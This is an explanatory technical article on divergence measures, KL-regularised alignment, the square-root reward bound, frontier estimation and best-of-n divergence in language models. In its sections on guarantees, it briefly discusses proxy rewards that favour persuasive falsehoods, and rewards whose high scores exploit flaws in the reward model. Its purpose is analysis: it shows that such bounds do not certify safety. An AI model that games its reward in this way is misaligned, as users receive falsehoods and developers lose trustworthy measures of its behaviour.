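# Information-Theoretic Guarantees for Aligned Language Models

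## Policies, rewards and measures of divergence

Aligning a language model means changing its behaviour so that its outputs better match what people want, for instance by making them more helpful or less dangerous. Developers usually start from a model whose behaviour they have already studied. They score its responses with a numerical reward and train it to earn higher scores while keeping it statistically close to its starting point. Information theory provides ways to measure how far the aligned model's output distribution is from the original's, and to prove what follows about the aligned model when the two are close.

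### Models as distributions over responses

A language model can be treated as a probability distribution over responses. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every complete response y, and those probabilities sum to one. Models produce text in small pieces called tokens, but we can work with whole responses because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. Researchers in reinforcement learning, a family of methods that train a system by rewarding what it does, call such a distribution a policy.

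The reference model, π_ref, is the model before alignment. The aligned policy, π, is the model's distribution over responses after alignment. A reward r(x,y) assigns a number to each prompt x and response y. In practice, a second model fitted to human comparisons computes this number. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, describes the usual assumption that a person prefers response a to response b with probability exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))). This probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to every response's reward does not change it. A reward fitted this way is called a proxy reward, and the quality it is meant to measure is called the true reward.

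Best-of-n raises reward without training the model. The developer draws n responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. This changes the distribution of responses the user sees, so best-of-n also defines an aligned policy. With n = 1, this policy is the reference model.

### Ways of measuring divergence

Every measure below except total variation is an average or an extreme of the likelihood ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the factor by which alignment changes the probability of a response. The measures differ in how much weight they give to large ratios. To compare them, suppose alignment makes some response 1,000 times more likely, raising its probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100.

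The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio under the aligned policy:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and infinite if π gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under π_ref. In the case above, the response contributes 0.01 × log 1,000, or about 0.07 nats, because the logarithm reduces the factor of 1,000 to 6.9 and the weight of 0.01 reduces it again. KL therefore mostly reflects what the aligned policy does often, and is rather insensitive to large proportional changes in what it does rarely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the related problem that information measures built on KL can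 stay small while rare, extreme events dominate the outcome.

The order of the arguments in a KL divergence matters. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) explains that KL(π‖π_ref), usually called the reverse KL, discourages outputs that are unlikely under the reference model, while KL(π_ref‖π), the forward KL, penalises a policy for giving too little probability to outputs the reference model produces. The forward KL barely penalises the 1,000-fold increase above, because it weights each response by its probability under the reference model, which was 1 in 100,000 in that case.

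The chi-squared divergence squares the ratio before averaging, this time under the reference model:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]² − 1

The same response adds 10 to the chi-squared divergence, compared with 0.07 to the KL divergence. Some researchers prefer chi-squared as a penalty partly because of this sensitivity. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes a training method based on chi-squared, on the grounds that it captures uncertainty about the reward better than KL does.

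Rényi divergence joins these measures into one family, indexed by an order α:

D_α(π‖π_ref) = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]^α

*Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) collects the properties of Rényi divergence. As α approaches 1, it becomes KL. At α = 2, it equals log(1 + χ²). As α goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio, which depends only on the largest proportional increase in any response's probability, however rare that response is. In the running example, this is at least log 1,000, or about 6.9.

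Total variation works with differences instead of ratios:

TV(π, π_ref) = ½ Σ_y | π(y|x) − π_ref(y|x) |

Total variation equals the largest change in the probability of any set of responses. Van Erven and Harremoës omit the factor of one half from its definition, which changes the constants in their inequalities. A change in probability from 0.50 to 0.51 and one from 0.00001 to 0.01 contribute almost equally to total variation, although the second is a thousandfold increase.

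The measures come in a fixed order:

2·TV² ≤ KL ≤ D₂ ≤ χ², and D₂ ≤ D_∞

The leftmost inequality is Pinsker's. A limit on one quantity implies a limit on every quantity to its left, but not necessarily on those to its right. For example, two distributions can have a tiny KL divergence and an enormous chi-squared divergence. Pinsker's inequality gives no useful limit when the KL divergence is above 2 nats, because its bound on total variation then exceeds 1, and total variation is never greater than 1. Another inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL)), gives a bound below 1 at every finite KL, though only slightly below 1 when KL is large.

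### The data processing inequality

Most questions about a model concern some feature of its responses, such as their length, their reward or whether a reviewer would call them harmful. The data processing inequality connects the divergence between two models to the divergence between such features. Suppose a procedure T turns each response y into a result z, possibly with some randomness, and suppose it treats responses from both models identically. Write π_T and π_ref,T for the distributions of the results. Then

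D(π_T‖π_ref,T) ≤ D(π‖π_ref)

Processing cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. Van Erven and Harremoës prove this for Rényi divergence of every order from zero to infinity, which includes KL, and it also holds for chi-squared and total variation. This is because a summary merges responses and averages their likelihood ratios, which makes extreme ratios less extreme.

Under the inequality, a bound on the divergence between two models also applies to anything computed from their responses. If π lies within half a nat of π_ref, then the two distributions of response lengths lie within half a nat of each other, and so do the two distributions of any reviewer's verdicts. Applied to a harmful event, meaning a fixed set of responses judged harmful, the inequality turns a divergence bound into a limit on the event's probability. The theorem requires T to treat both models alike, so it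 does not cover a reviewer who knows which model wrote a response and judges one more leniently.

### Two objectives and their common solution

Developers trade reward against divergence in two ways. The penalised objective charges a price λ > 0 for each nat:

maximise E_π[r(x,y)] − λ · KL(π‖π_ref)

The constrained objective fixes a divergence budget Δ and maximises within it:

maximise E_π[r(x,y)] subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ Δ

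Here E_π is the average over responses drawn from π. The penalised form is still the standard description of reinforcement learning for language models. For example, *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) uses it in a study of how training code estimates the penalty.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, explain why the two forms are equivalent. The constrained problem is convex and the reference model strictly satisfies the constraint, so strong duality holds. Each binding budget therefore has a corresponding value of λ, and sweeping λ from large to small traces out the best reward available at every budget. At the optimum, a slightly larger budget increases the reward at a rate of λ per nat.

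Papers differ in how they apply the divergence budget across prompts. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) imposes it on each prompt separately, while *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024; later published in revised form by Mroueh and Nitsure, 2025) averages the divergence over prompts. Under an averaged budget, the same λ applies to all prompts, and a policy may move very far on a few of them.

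The solution has a closed form. Define the tilted policy as the reference model reweighted by exp(r/λ):

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/λ) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/λ)

The factor Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x,y) = λ log[π_λ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + λ log Z(x). Substituting this for the reward in the penalised objective gives, for any policy π at all,

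E_π[r] − λ · KL(π‖π_ref) = λ log Z(x) − λ · KL(π‖π_λ)

Only the last term depends on π. KL is never negative and is zero only when its arguments are equal, so π_λ is the unique optimum and the optimal value is λ log Z(x). *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses this argument. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) derives the same policy by differentiating the objective, using a Lagrange multiplier to make the probabilities sum to one. Both derivations require Z(x) to be finite, which bounded rewards guarantee.

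The identity also shows that a policy π that misses the optimum falls short by exactly λ · KL(π‖π_λ). This matters because no training method computes the tilt by listing every response. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the usual practice, in which the model samples responses, scores them and updates its parameters step by step. A lemma of Yang and colleagues shows that, in the notation used here, a policy that respects the budget and falls short of the best reward by at most ε is within ε/λ nats of the tilted policy in KL divergence.

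Tilting only reweights the reference model's responses, so a response with zero probability under that model keeps zero probability at any λ. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) similarly note in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* that a method that trains towards a tilted target can preserve or reweight only the kinds of behaviour already present in the reference. Kang adds a limit on the size of the change. If every reward lies between −B and B, each likelihood ratio lies between exp(−2B/λ) and exp(2B/λ). Both facts are less reassuring than they sound, because language models give nearly every string of tokens some positive probability, however small, and the upper limit grows very quickly as λ falls.

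### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.900, 0.099 and 0.001, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 5. With λ = 1 the reweighted values are 0.900, 0.099 × e ≈ 0.269 and 0.001 × e⁵ ≈ 0.148. They sum to Z ≈ 1.318, and dividing by Z gives the tilted policy. Repeating the calculation at other penalties gives the following:

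| Policy | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | KL from reference (nats) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Tilted, λ = 2 | 0.837 | 0.152 | 0.011 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Tilted, λ = 1 | 0.683 | 0.204 | 0.113 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Tilted, λ = 0.5 | 0.038 | 0.031 | 0.931 | 6.21 | 4.69 |

At λ = 1, the rarest response is about 113 times as likely as it was before the tilt, and the divergence is roughly half a nat. Kang's limit, with the rewards shifted to run from −2.5 to 2.5, is a factor of e⁵ ≈ 148, so this increase is most of what the limit allows. Halving λ again makes the originally rarest response the most likely one. The divergence can be at most log 1,000, about 6.9 nats, when that response has all the probability, so a divergence budget above that level has no effect.

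The other measures give quite different values for the λ = 1 policy. Total variation is 0.22, D₂ is 2.6, the log of the largest ratio is 4.7 and chi-squared is 12.6. Nearly all of the chi-squared value comes from the third response. That response contributes 0.53 nats to the KL divergence, the second contributes 0.15, and the first contributes −0.19 because it is now less likely than before. Consistent with the data processing inequality, recording only whether the third response appeared reduces the KL divergence slightly, from 0.49 to 0.43 nats.

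Reversing the KL term changes the form of the optimal policy. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the optimum for each direction. When the penalty is λ · KL(π_ref‖π), the optimal policy is λπ_ref(y|x)/(c − r(x,y)), where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. With the same three responses and λ still equal to 1, this policy gives the rarest response a probability of about 0.80.

### Three kinds of guarantee

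Papers in this area use the word "guarantee" for statements that answer different questions, and the λ = 1 policy illustrates each of them.

A limit on reward gain is an upper bound on how much the average reward can rise for a given divergence. In the example, the average rises by 0.66 with a divergence of 0.49 nats, and a theorem of this kind would bound how much more any method could have achieved with the same divergence. This helps in judging training algorithms, but a low bound does not make a model safer, because it limits only how much reward training can gain.

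A limit on the loss from a wrong reward concerns the gap between the proxy reward and the true reward. Suppose the third response is a persuasive falsehood that the reward model scores at 5 but whose true reward is −5. The average proxy reward still rises from 0.10 to 0.77, while the average true reward falls from 0.09 to −0.36. Any theorem that limits such a fall needs an assumption about the reward model's errors. That assumption must cover responses that the reference model almost never produces, which are the ones developers have the least evidence about.

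An upper bound on the probability q of a harmful event under the aligned policy is calculated from the event's probability p under the reference model and a divergence, without using the reward. If the third response is the harmful one, p is 0.001 and q is 0.113, so any valid bound at 0.49 nats of KL must be at least 0.113. The four main contributions that Mroueh lists concern the divergence of best-of-n and the average reward, proxy or true. None of them bounds the probability of harm, and the average reward can improve while a rare harmful response becomes a hundred times more common.

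## How a divergence budget limits the average reward

The tilted policy earns the highest average reward available within its divergence budget. That maximum depends on how the reward is distributed under the reference model, especially how often that model produces responses with very high scores. The square-root law gives an upper limit on the gain from a single number that describes the spread of the rewards. A more recent result gives the exact gain, which developers can estimate from samples of the reference model before training.

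### Deriving the square-root law

For any policy π, the identity derived above for the penalised objective gives E_π[r] − λ · KL(π‖π_ref) = λ log Z − λ · KL(π‖π_λ). The last term is never positive, so dropping it leaves an inequality. Dividing by λ and writing h for r/λ gives

E_π[h] ≤ KL(π‖π_ref) + log E_ref[exp(h)]

where E_ref is the average over responses drawn from the reference model. The inequality holds for any function h of the response that keeps the last term finite, and it becomes an equality when π is the reference model reweighted by exp(h). Textbooks usually present it as the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which defines the KL divergence as the largest value that E_π[h] − log E_ref[exp(h)] can take over all functions h.

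Mroueh applies the formula to a rescaled reward. Let μ be the average reward under the reference model, let t be any positive number, and set h = t(r − μ). Then

t · (E_π[r] − μ) ≤ KL(π‖π_ref) + log E_ref[exp(t(r − μ))]

The final term depends only on the reference model. It is large when the reference model sometimes produces responses that score far above its average. The sub-Gaussian assumption limits this term to t²σ²/2 for every t, where σ² is a fixed variance. A normal distribution with variance σ² meets that limit exactly. Substituting the limit and dividing by t gives

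E_π[r] − μ ≤ KL(π‖π_ref)/t + tσ²/2

Every positive t gives a valid bound, so we can choose the one that makes the right-hand side smallest. The first term falls as t grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives t = √(2KL)/σ, at which point both terms equal σ√(KL/2). Their sum is the square-root law:

E_π[r] − E_ref[r] ≤ √(2σ² · KL(π‖π_ref))

With σ = 1 and a budget of 10 nats, the best t is about 4.47, each term is about 2.24, and the average reward can rise by at most 4.5. Each additional nat raises this limit by less than the one before. The first nat raises it by 1.41 and the tenth by only 0.23, and doubling the limit to 8.9 takes 40 nats.

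If the reward is normally distributed under the reference model, tilting that model by exp(r/λ) reaches the limit exactly. The tilt raises the average reward by σ²/λ, leaves its variance unchanged, and produces a KL divergence of σ²/(2λ²) nats. In the example with 10 nats, the aligned policy's average response scores as high as the top four in a million responses from the reference model. Experiments published in 2022 and 2023 had found that reward rose roughly with the square root of KL. The law only partly explains this pattern, because an upper bound does not explain why trained models should come close to it.

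The law holds for each prompt separately. It also holds for the average gain and average KL across prompts if the same σ is valid for every prompt. Applying the law to −r shows that the average reward cannot fall by more than the same amount.

The value of σ is never smaller than the standard deviation of the reward, and it can be much larger. In the three-response example, the reward has a standard deviation of 0.34 under the reference model, but the smallest σ that satisfies the assumption is about 1.32. The response that scores 5 appears only once in a thousand draws, so it adds little to the standard deviation, but it dominates the exponential average when t is large. A developer who used the standard deviation as σ would get a limit of 0.33 at 0.49 nats, about half the tilted policy's actual gain of 0.66.

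### Bounded and sub-gamma rewards

If every reward lies between −B and B, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in average reward to √(2B² · KL), which is the square-root law with σ = B. More generally, a reward confined to an interval of width w is sub-Gaussian with σ at most w/2. Bounded rewards therefore satisfy the sub-Gaussian assumption, but the resulting limit is weak. It reaches w at 2 nats, and no policy can raise the average reward by more than w, so a limit based only on the range adds no information beyond that point. In the three-response example, the width is 5, so σ = 2.5 and the limit at 0.49 nats is 2.48, almost four times the actual gain.

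Mroueh considers bounded rewards unrealistic because most reward models end in a linear layer, whose output has no built-in maximum. The reward must have a maximum when response length is limited, but developers do not know it, and a σ based on it would probably be too large to be useful.

A sub-gamma reward has an upper tail that can be heavier than a normal distribution's and as heavy as an exponential distribution's. Its definition adds a scale c > 0 and replaces the limit t²σ²/2 with t²σ²/(2(1 − ct)), for t between 0 and 1/c. Repeating the minimisation over t gives

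E_π[r] − E_ref[r] ≤ √(2σ² · KL) + c · KL

The square-root term is larger for budgets below 2σ²/c² nats, and the linear term is larger above that. An exponentially distributed reward with mean 1 satisfies the definition with σ = c = 1, so its gain at 10 nats is at most 14.5. The exact maximum is about 12.6, nearly three times the maximum for a normally distributed reward with the same variance and budget.

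These limits cannot hold under weaker assumptions about the tail. Mroueh uses a lemma from the textbook *Concentration Inequalities* by Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart, which shows that the condition on the exponential average and the limit on reward gain are equivalent. If the reward violates the sub-Gaussian condition for some positive t and a given σ, at least one policy gains more than √(2σ² · KL). For a reward with a heavy upper tail, the exponential average is infinite at every positive t, and the derivation gives no limit.

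### Why a better algorithm cannot pass the limit

The derivation does not depend on how the developer produced π, so it covers policies trained by reinforcement learning, policies that select among samples, and policies that no existing method could find. The right-hand side contains only the divergence and the tail of the reward under the reference model. Mroueh therefore concludes that a better algorithm cannot break the limit. The revised version by Mroueh and Nitsure keeps the condition that the reward has sub-Gaussian tails under the reference model.

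An algorithm can still move a policy closer to the limit, but raising the limit at the same divergence requires changing the reference model or the reward. Mroueh suggests aiming for a reference model whose rewards have sub-gamma or exponential tails, so that the limit grows roughly in proportion to KL at large budgets. Such a model already produces excellent responses occasionally, and alignment makes them common. Multiplying the reward by ten doesn't help, because σ also grows tenfold and the ranking of responses stays the same.

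A heavier upper tail is desirable if the highest scores go to excellent answers, because there is more to gain. If they go to responses that exploit a flaw in the reward model, the heavier tail lets a policy reach those responses with less divergence.

### When the aligned policy's tails are also known

The square-root law uses only the spread of rewards under the reference model. Alignment often narrows that spread, since the aligned policy gives most of its probability to high-scoring responses. Mroueh derives a second family of bounds that takes this into account. Suppose the reward is sub-Gaussian with variance σ_ref² under the reference model and σ_π² under the aligned policy. Then for any order α between 0 and 1,

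E_π[r] − E_ref[r] ≤ √( 2 · [(1 − α)σ_π² + ασ_ref²] · D_α(π‖π_ref)/α )

where D_α is the Rényi divergence. As α approaches 1, this becomes the original law. As α approaches 0, D_α/α approaches KL(π_ref‖π), and the bound becomes √(2σ_π² · KL(π_ref‖π)). That is the original law with the two policies exchanged. Since both limits are valid, the smaller one applies.

Suppose the reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference model, and normal with mean 4 and standard deviation 0.1 under the aligned policy. The divergence KL(π‖π_ref) is 9.8 nats, so the original law allows a gain of 4.43. KL(π_ref‖π) is about 847 nats, but the bound that uses it multiplies it by the aligned policy's reward variance, which is only 0.01, and allows a gain of 4.12. The true gain is 4. The second bound is only modestly tighter and requires knowledge of the aligned policy, so it is more useful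 for analysing a finished model than for predicting what training will achieve.

Mroueh also concludes that a developer who limits D_α for some α below 1, instead of KL, may be lowering the maximum reward a policy can earn. This agrees with earlier experiments cited in the same paper, in which policies trained under related constraints earned less reward than those trained under a KL constraint.

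Another theorem by Mroueh covers rewards measured on finite samples, and assumes nothing about the aligned policy's tails. Take m responses from the reference model and m from the tilted policy, with λ below 1. For any s > 0, the measured gain exceeds

√(2σ² · KL) + λ · (D_{1/λ} − KL) + 2s

with probability at most exp(−ms²/(2σ²)) + exp(−m(1/λ − 1)s). For the three-response policy at λ = 0.5, the middle term is 0.28, and it does not shrink as m grows. The measured averages do converge to their true values, which obey the original law, so this term comes from the method of proof and does not describe a gain that a developer would see with large samples.

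### The exact gain of the tilted policy

Monteiro Paes and colleagues point to three weaknesses of the square-root law. It gives only an upper bound, it requires sub-Gaussian rewards, and its right-hand side contains the divergence of an optimal policy that nobody has yet trained. They replace it with an equation. For the tilted policy, r = λ log(π_λ/π_ref) + λ log Z. Averaging this under each policy and subtracting gives

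E_{π_λ}[r] = λ · KL(π_λ‖π_ref) + λ log Z

E_ref[r] = −λ · KL(π_ref‖π_λ) + λ log Z

E_{π_λ}[r] − E_ref[r] = λ · [ KL(π_λ‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π_λ) ]

The best gain is therefore λ times the Jeffreys divergence, which is the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions. The derivation holds for any reward distribution for which Z and the two averages are finite.

The three-response example confirms the equation. At λ = 1, the divergences are 0.49 and 0.17 nats, which add up to the gain of 0.66. The table compares the exact gain with the square-root limit, calculated with the smallest valid σ, 1.32.

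| λ | KL(π_λ‖π_ref) | KL(π_ref‖π_λ) | Exact gain | Square-root limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 6.21 | 2.96 | 4.58 | 4.64 |

The square-root limit is about three times too high at the smallest budget and almost exact at the largest, because σ has to be large enough for the worst value of t, which is about 2.8 in this example. The tilted policy at λ = 0.5 corresponds to t = 2, fairly close to that value, and the policy at λ = 2 corresponds to t = 0.5.

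When the reward is normally distributed, the two divergences are equal and the equation reduces to the square-root law. For other rewards, the gain depends on more than the divergence from the reference model, so two tasks with the same budget can have very different limits. The square-root law is still convenient when a developer knows little about the reward beyond σ.

The equation describes only the tilted policy, but every other method can be measured against it. On a graph of average reward against divergence, the tilted policies form the upper edge of what is achievable, called the Pareto frontier. The vertical distance from any policy π to the frontier is the shortfall derived earlier, λ · KL(π‖π_λ), where π_λ is the tilted policy with the same divergence from the reference model as π.

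### Estimating the frontier from reference samples

The equation still contains the tilted policy, which developers cannot sample from directly. Monteiro Paes and colleagues remove it by rewriting the gain as a covariance under the reference model:

E_{π_λ}[r] − E_ref[r] = Cov_ref( r, exp(r/λ)/Z )

The second quantity in the covariance is the likelihood ratio π_λ/π_ref. Weighting each reference response by this ratio turns an average under the reference model into an average under the tilted policy. Because the ratio averages to one under the reference model, subtracting the original average reward leaves the covariance between the reward and the ratio. At λ = 1, the ratios for the three responses are 0.76, 2.06 and 112.6. The weighted average reward is 0.77, the original average is 0.10, and the difference is again 0.66. The same formula works when the measured reward differs from the one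 in the exponential, so it can also be used to study proxy rewards.

To estimate the gain for one prompt, a developer draws n responses from the reference model, scores them, and weights each in proportion to exp(r/λ). The estimated gain is the weighted average score minus the plain average. The estimated divergence is the weighted average score divided by λ, minus the logarithm of the estimated Z. Repeating this for many values of λ traces the whole frontier without any training.

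Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that both estimates converge to the true values, with errors that shrink as 1/√n when certain exponential averages are finite. In their experiments, fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt were usually enough. Convergence was slower at small λ, where a few high-scoring responses have most of the weight. With 10 or 100 samples, the estimated frontier was too low and stopped at too small a divergence. The curves for 1,000 and 10,000 samples nearly overlapped across most of the range.

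The estimated divergence cannot exceed log n, where n is the number of samples, because it equals the divergence between the weights and a uniform distribution over those samples. For 10,000 samples, this limit is 9.21 nats. Likewise, the estimated reward cannot exceed the best score in the sample.

Rare responses can therefore cause large errors. In the three-response example, 1,000 draws miss the third response about 37% of the time. When that happens, the estimated gain at λ = 0.5 is about 0.35, but the true gain is 4.58. Nothing in the sample would reveal the error, and a confidence interval calculated by resampling the same draws wouldn't account for it. This matters for safety because a harmful response with a high reward could be just as rare.

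### How trained models compare with the frontier

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested several alignment methods on two tasks. The first was summarisation on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of candidate summaries and human judgements of which is better. The reference model and the reward model were both fine-tuned on this dataset from Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter language model. The second task was safety on BeaverTails, a collection of prompts written to draw out harmful responses. Here the reference model was Zephyr-7B, and the researchers trained a reward model on PKU-SafeRLHF, a separate dataset of pairwise safety preferences.

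They estimated each frontier from 10,000 reference samples per prompt, with λ between 0.01 and 10. They compared it with best-of-n for n from 1 to 10,000, using a divergence estimator that Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proposed in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2025). The other three methods change the model's parameters. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) are reinforcement learning algorithms that sample responses and make high-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on the human comparisons, without a reward model.

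These three methods are sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, so the experiments included 13 combinations of settings each for PPO and GRPO on BeaverTails, 15 each on TL;DR, and 18 for DPO on each task. The table gives the largest reward gain from any of these runs within the divergence range of the estimated frontier, which was 0 to 9.14 nats for BeaverTails and 0 to 7.96 nats for TL;DR.

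| Method | BeaverTails gain | Share of limit | TL;DR gain | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 100% | 0.387 | 100% |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 98% | 0.385 | 99% |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 77% | 0.282 | 73% |
| PPO | 2.084 | 75% | 0.214 | 55% |
| DPO | 1.690 | 61% | 0.218 | 56% |

Best-of-n stayed on or near the frontier at every value of n, and the three training methods were well below it at every divergence tested. The main comparison excludes the two highest PPO runs on TL;DR because the curves were too noisy. The best remaining run gained 0.187, about 48% of the limit.

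The method used to estimate the frontier partly explains why best-of-n matches it so closely at the largest divergences. At very small λ, the estimate approaches the best score among 10,000 samples, which is also what best-of-10,000 returns on average. The match at smaller divergences is stronger evidence because the estimate there averages over many responses. It is also a little surprising, since an earlier proof cited in the paper shows that best-of-n cannot reach the frontier exactly at any finite n, though the gap was evidently small in these two tasks.

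The training methods' shortfall does not seem to be specific to one run. Across five random seeds on BeaverTails, the area under the curve of reward against divergence was between 4.8 and 5.1 for PPO and between 3.8 and 4.2 for GRPO. On TL;DR, it was between 1.7 and 2.4 for PPO and between 1.3 and 2.0 for GRPO. PPO did better on this measure, but GRPO reached the higher maximum on both tasks, so it is unclear from these experiments which is more efficient. DPO is at a disadvantage in any such comparison because its training does not involve the reward used to judge it.

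Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest two possible causes of the shortfall. The training methods use fewer samples per prompt than best-of-n does, and the reward may be poorly calibrated for them. They did not test either explanation. Both reference models are small by current standards, so the gap may differ in size for the largest models. Best-of-n needed almost 10,000 responses and 10,000 reward calculations per prompt to approach the frontier at high divergence, and the researchers consider this impractical for a deployed system.

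All of these results limit how well a policy can score on a given reward, but they do not certify that the policy is safe, even on BeaverTails, where the reward is meant to measure safety. We cannot tell from a gain of 2.7 in average reward how many responses are still harmful, or how harmful the worst ones are. Monteiro Paes and colleagues make a similar criticism of win rates, which count how often one response beats another. A response that begins with a refusal and then gives malicious instructions might beat one that gives them immediately, though both are unsafe.

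The square-root law applies whatever the reward measures. If someone trained a model on a reward for complying with harmful requests, with σ = 1 under the reference model, a budget of 10 nats would allow the average reward to rise by the same 4.5.

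## The divergence produced by best-of-n sampling

A developer who trains a policy by reinforcement learning has to measure the policy's divergence from the reference model afterwards, because it depends on the reward, the training settings and the length of the run. With best-of-n, the developer chooses n, which alone sets an upper limit on the divergence for every prompt and reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) relies on this property when it compares ways of optimising a reward, since capping the number of samples caps the divergence in advance.

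### Deriving the formula from ranks

Suppose that no two responses have the same reward and that each response has negligible probability. A response's quantile rank u is the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher. The ranks of responses drawn from the reference model are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the reward measures.

The best of n draws has a rank below u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability u^n. Differentiating gives the density of the best draw's rank, n·u^(n−1). The density under the reference model is 1, so n·u^(n−1) is also the likelihood ratio of a response with rank u. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio under best-of-n:

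KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log(n·u^(n−1)) du = log n − (n−1)/n

The last step uses the mean of log u, which is −1/n when u has density n·u^(n−1). The divergence is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. A limit of 10 nats allows about 60,000 draws.

The likelihood ratio is largest at the top rank, where it equals n. At n = 16, the highest-ranked responses become 16 times as likely, and a response of median rank becomes about 2,000 times less likely. The ratio still cannot exceed n when some responses are common or have the same reward. Best-of-n can return a response only if it appears among the n draws, which happens with probability at most n times the response's probability under the reference model.

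A KL budget does not imply such a cap. In the three-response example, the tilted policy at λ = 1 has a smaller divergence than best-of-16, yet it makes the rarest response 113 times as likely.

### Ties and the reduction to exponential variables

In practice, different responses often get the same reward. For example, a program that marks answers to a mathematics problem as right or wrong gives only two scores. Beirami and colleagues proved their result assuming that the set of responses is finite and that no two responses have the same reward. Mroueh removed both assumptions with a proof based on exponential random variables, and the revised version with Nitsure keeps this approach.

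The proof starts with n independent exponential variables, each with mean 1. The formula u = 1 − exp(−E) converts an exponential variable E into a rank, and the reward's quantile function converts the rank into a reward. Neither step reverses the order of two values, so the largest exponential variable gives the largest reward. The divergence between the largest of n exponential variables and a single one is log n − (n−1)/n, by the same integral as before. By the data processing inequality, converting the variables into rewards cannot increase this divergence.

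The proof must then extend the bound from rewards to responses. Mroueh assumes a "stochastic inverse", a random procedure that receives only a reward and produces a response. It must turn the reference model's rewards into the reference model's responses, and best-of-n's rewards into best-of-n's responses. If such a procedure exists, the data processing inequality applies again and the bound also holds for the responses.

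Breaking ties at random makes the assumption true. Suppose three of the 16 draws share the highest reward. Each is an independent draw from the reference model's responses with that reward, and so is the one the developer picks at random. The same procedure, drawing from the reference model's responses with the given reward, therefore works for both policies.

Breaking ties by choosing the shortest response would violate the assumption, because best-of-n would then favour shorter responses among those with equal rewards. The bound would still hold, because the reward and the tie-breaking rule together form a more detailed ranking to which the proof applies.

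### Why the formula is only an upper bound

Earlier papers on summarisation and on reward-model overoptimisation used log n − (n−1)/n as the exact divergence of best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues showed that this expression is an upper bound and that the true value can be far lower.

In one example, two responses are equally likely and one has a higher reward. Best-of-n returns the worse response only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2^n. At n = 16, best-of-n almost always returns the better response, and the true KL divergence is 0.69 nats, while the formula log n − (n − 1)/n gives 1.84. As n grows, the true divergence approaches log 2, but the formula's value increases without limit.

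The difference arises because many ranks can produce the same text. A response with probability 0.5, for example, covers half of the interval of ranks. Its likelihood ratio is the average of n·u^(n−1) over that half, and this averaging lowers the KL divergence.

Beirami and colleagues prove that the gap between the formula and the actual divergence is at most 2n(n−1) times the probability that two independent draws from the reference model match. If that probability is one in a million, the gap at n = 100 is at most 0.02 nats, compared with a formula value of 3.62. The probability is usually much lower for long answers but may be higher for short factual ones. The gap becomes large when n is much greater than 1/ε, where ε is the reference probability of the highest-scoring response, because further draws then mostly repeat a response already found.

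To get a better estimate, they use the reference probability ε of the response that best-of-n actually returned. Let a = (1 − ε)^n, the probability that n new draws would all miss that response. The estimate is

a · [log n + (n−1)·log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + (1−a) · log((1−a)/ε)

When nε is small, a is close to 1 and the estimate approaches the original formula. When nε is large, a is close to 0 and the estimate approaches log(1/ε). The estimate agrees with the true divergence to four decimal places for the two equally likely responses at n = 16. It varies with the response returned, so a developer would average it over several runs.

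Beirami and colleagues prove that the estimate never exceeds the original formula. They also conjecture that the estimate's average is never below the true divergence. Tens of thousands of randomly generated cases support the conjecture, but it remains unproven, so a developer who needs a guarantee should still use the formula.

In their tests on uniform distributions over 10 to 10,000 responses, the true divergence levelled off once n reached roughly the number of responses, and the estimate followed it closely. They also tested a case with 200 responses in which the three best had probabilities of 0.00001, 0.001 and 0.1. The divergence rose in steps as n became large enough for each of the three to be likely to appear. The average estimate followed these steps, but individual estimates varied widely when they depended on whether a rare response appeared.

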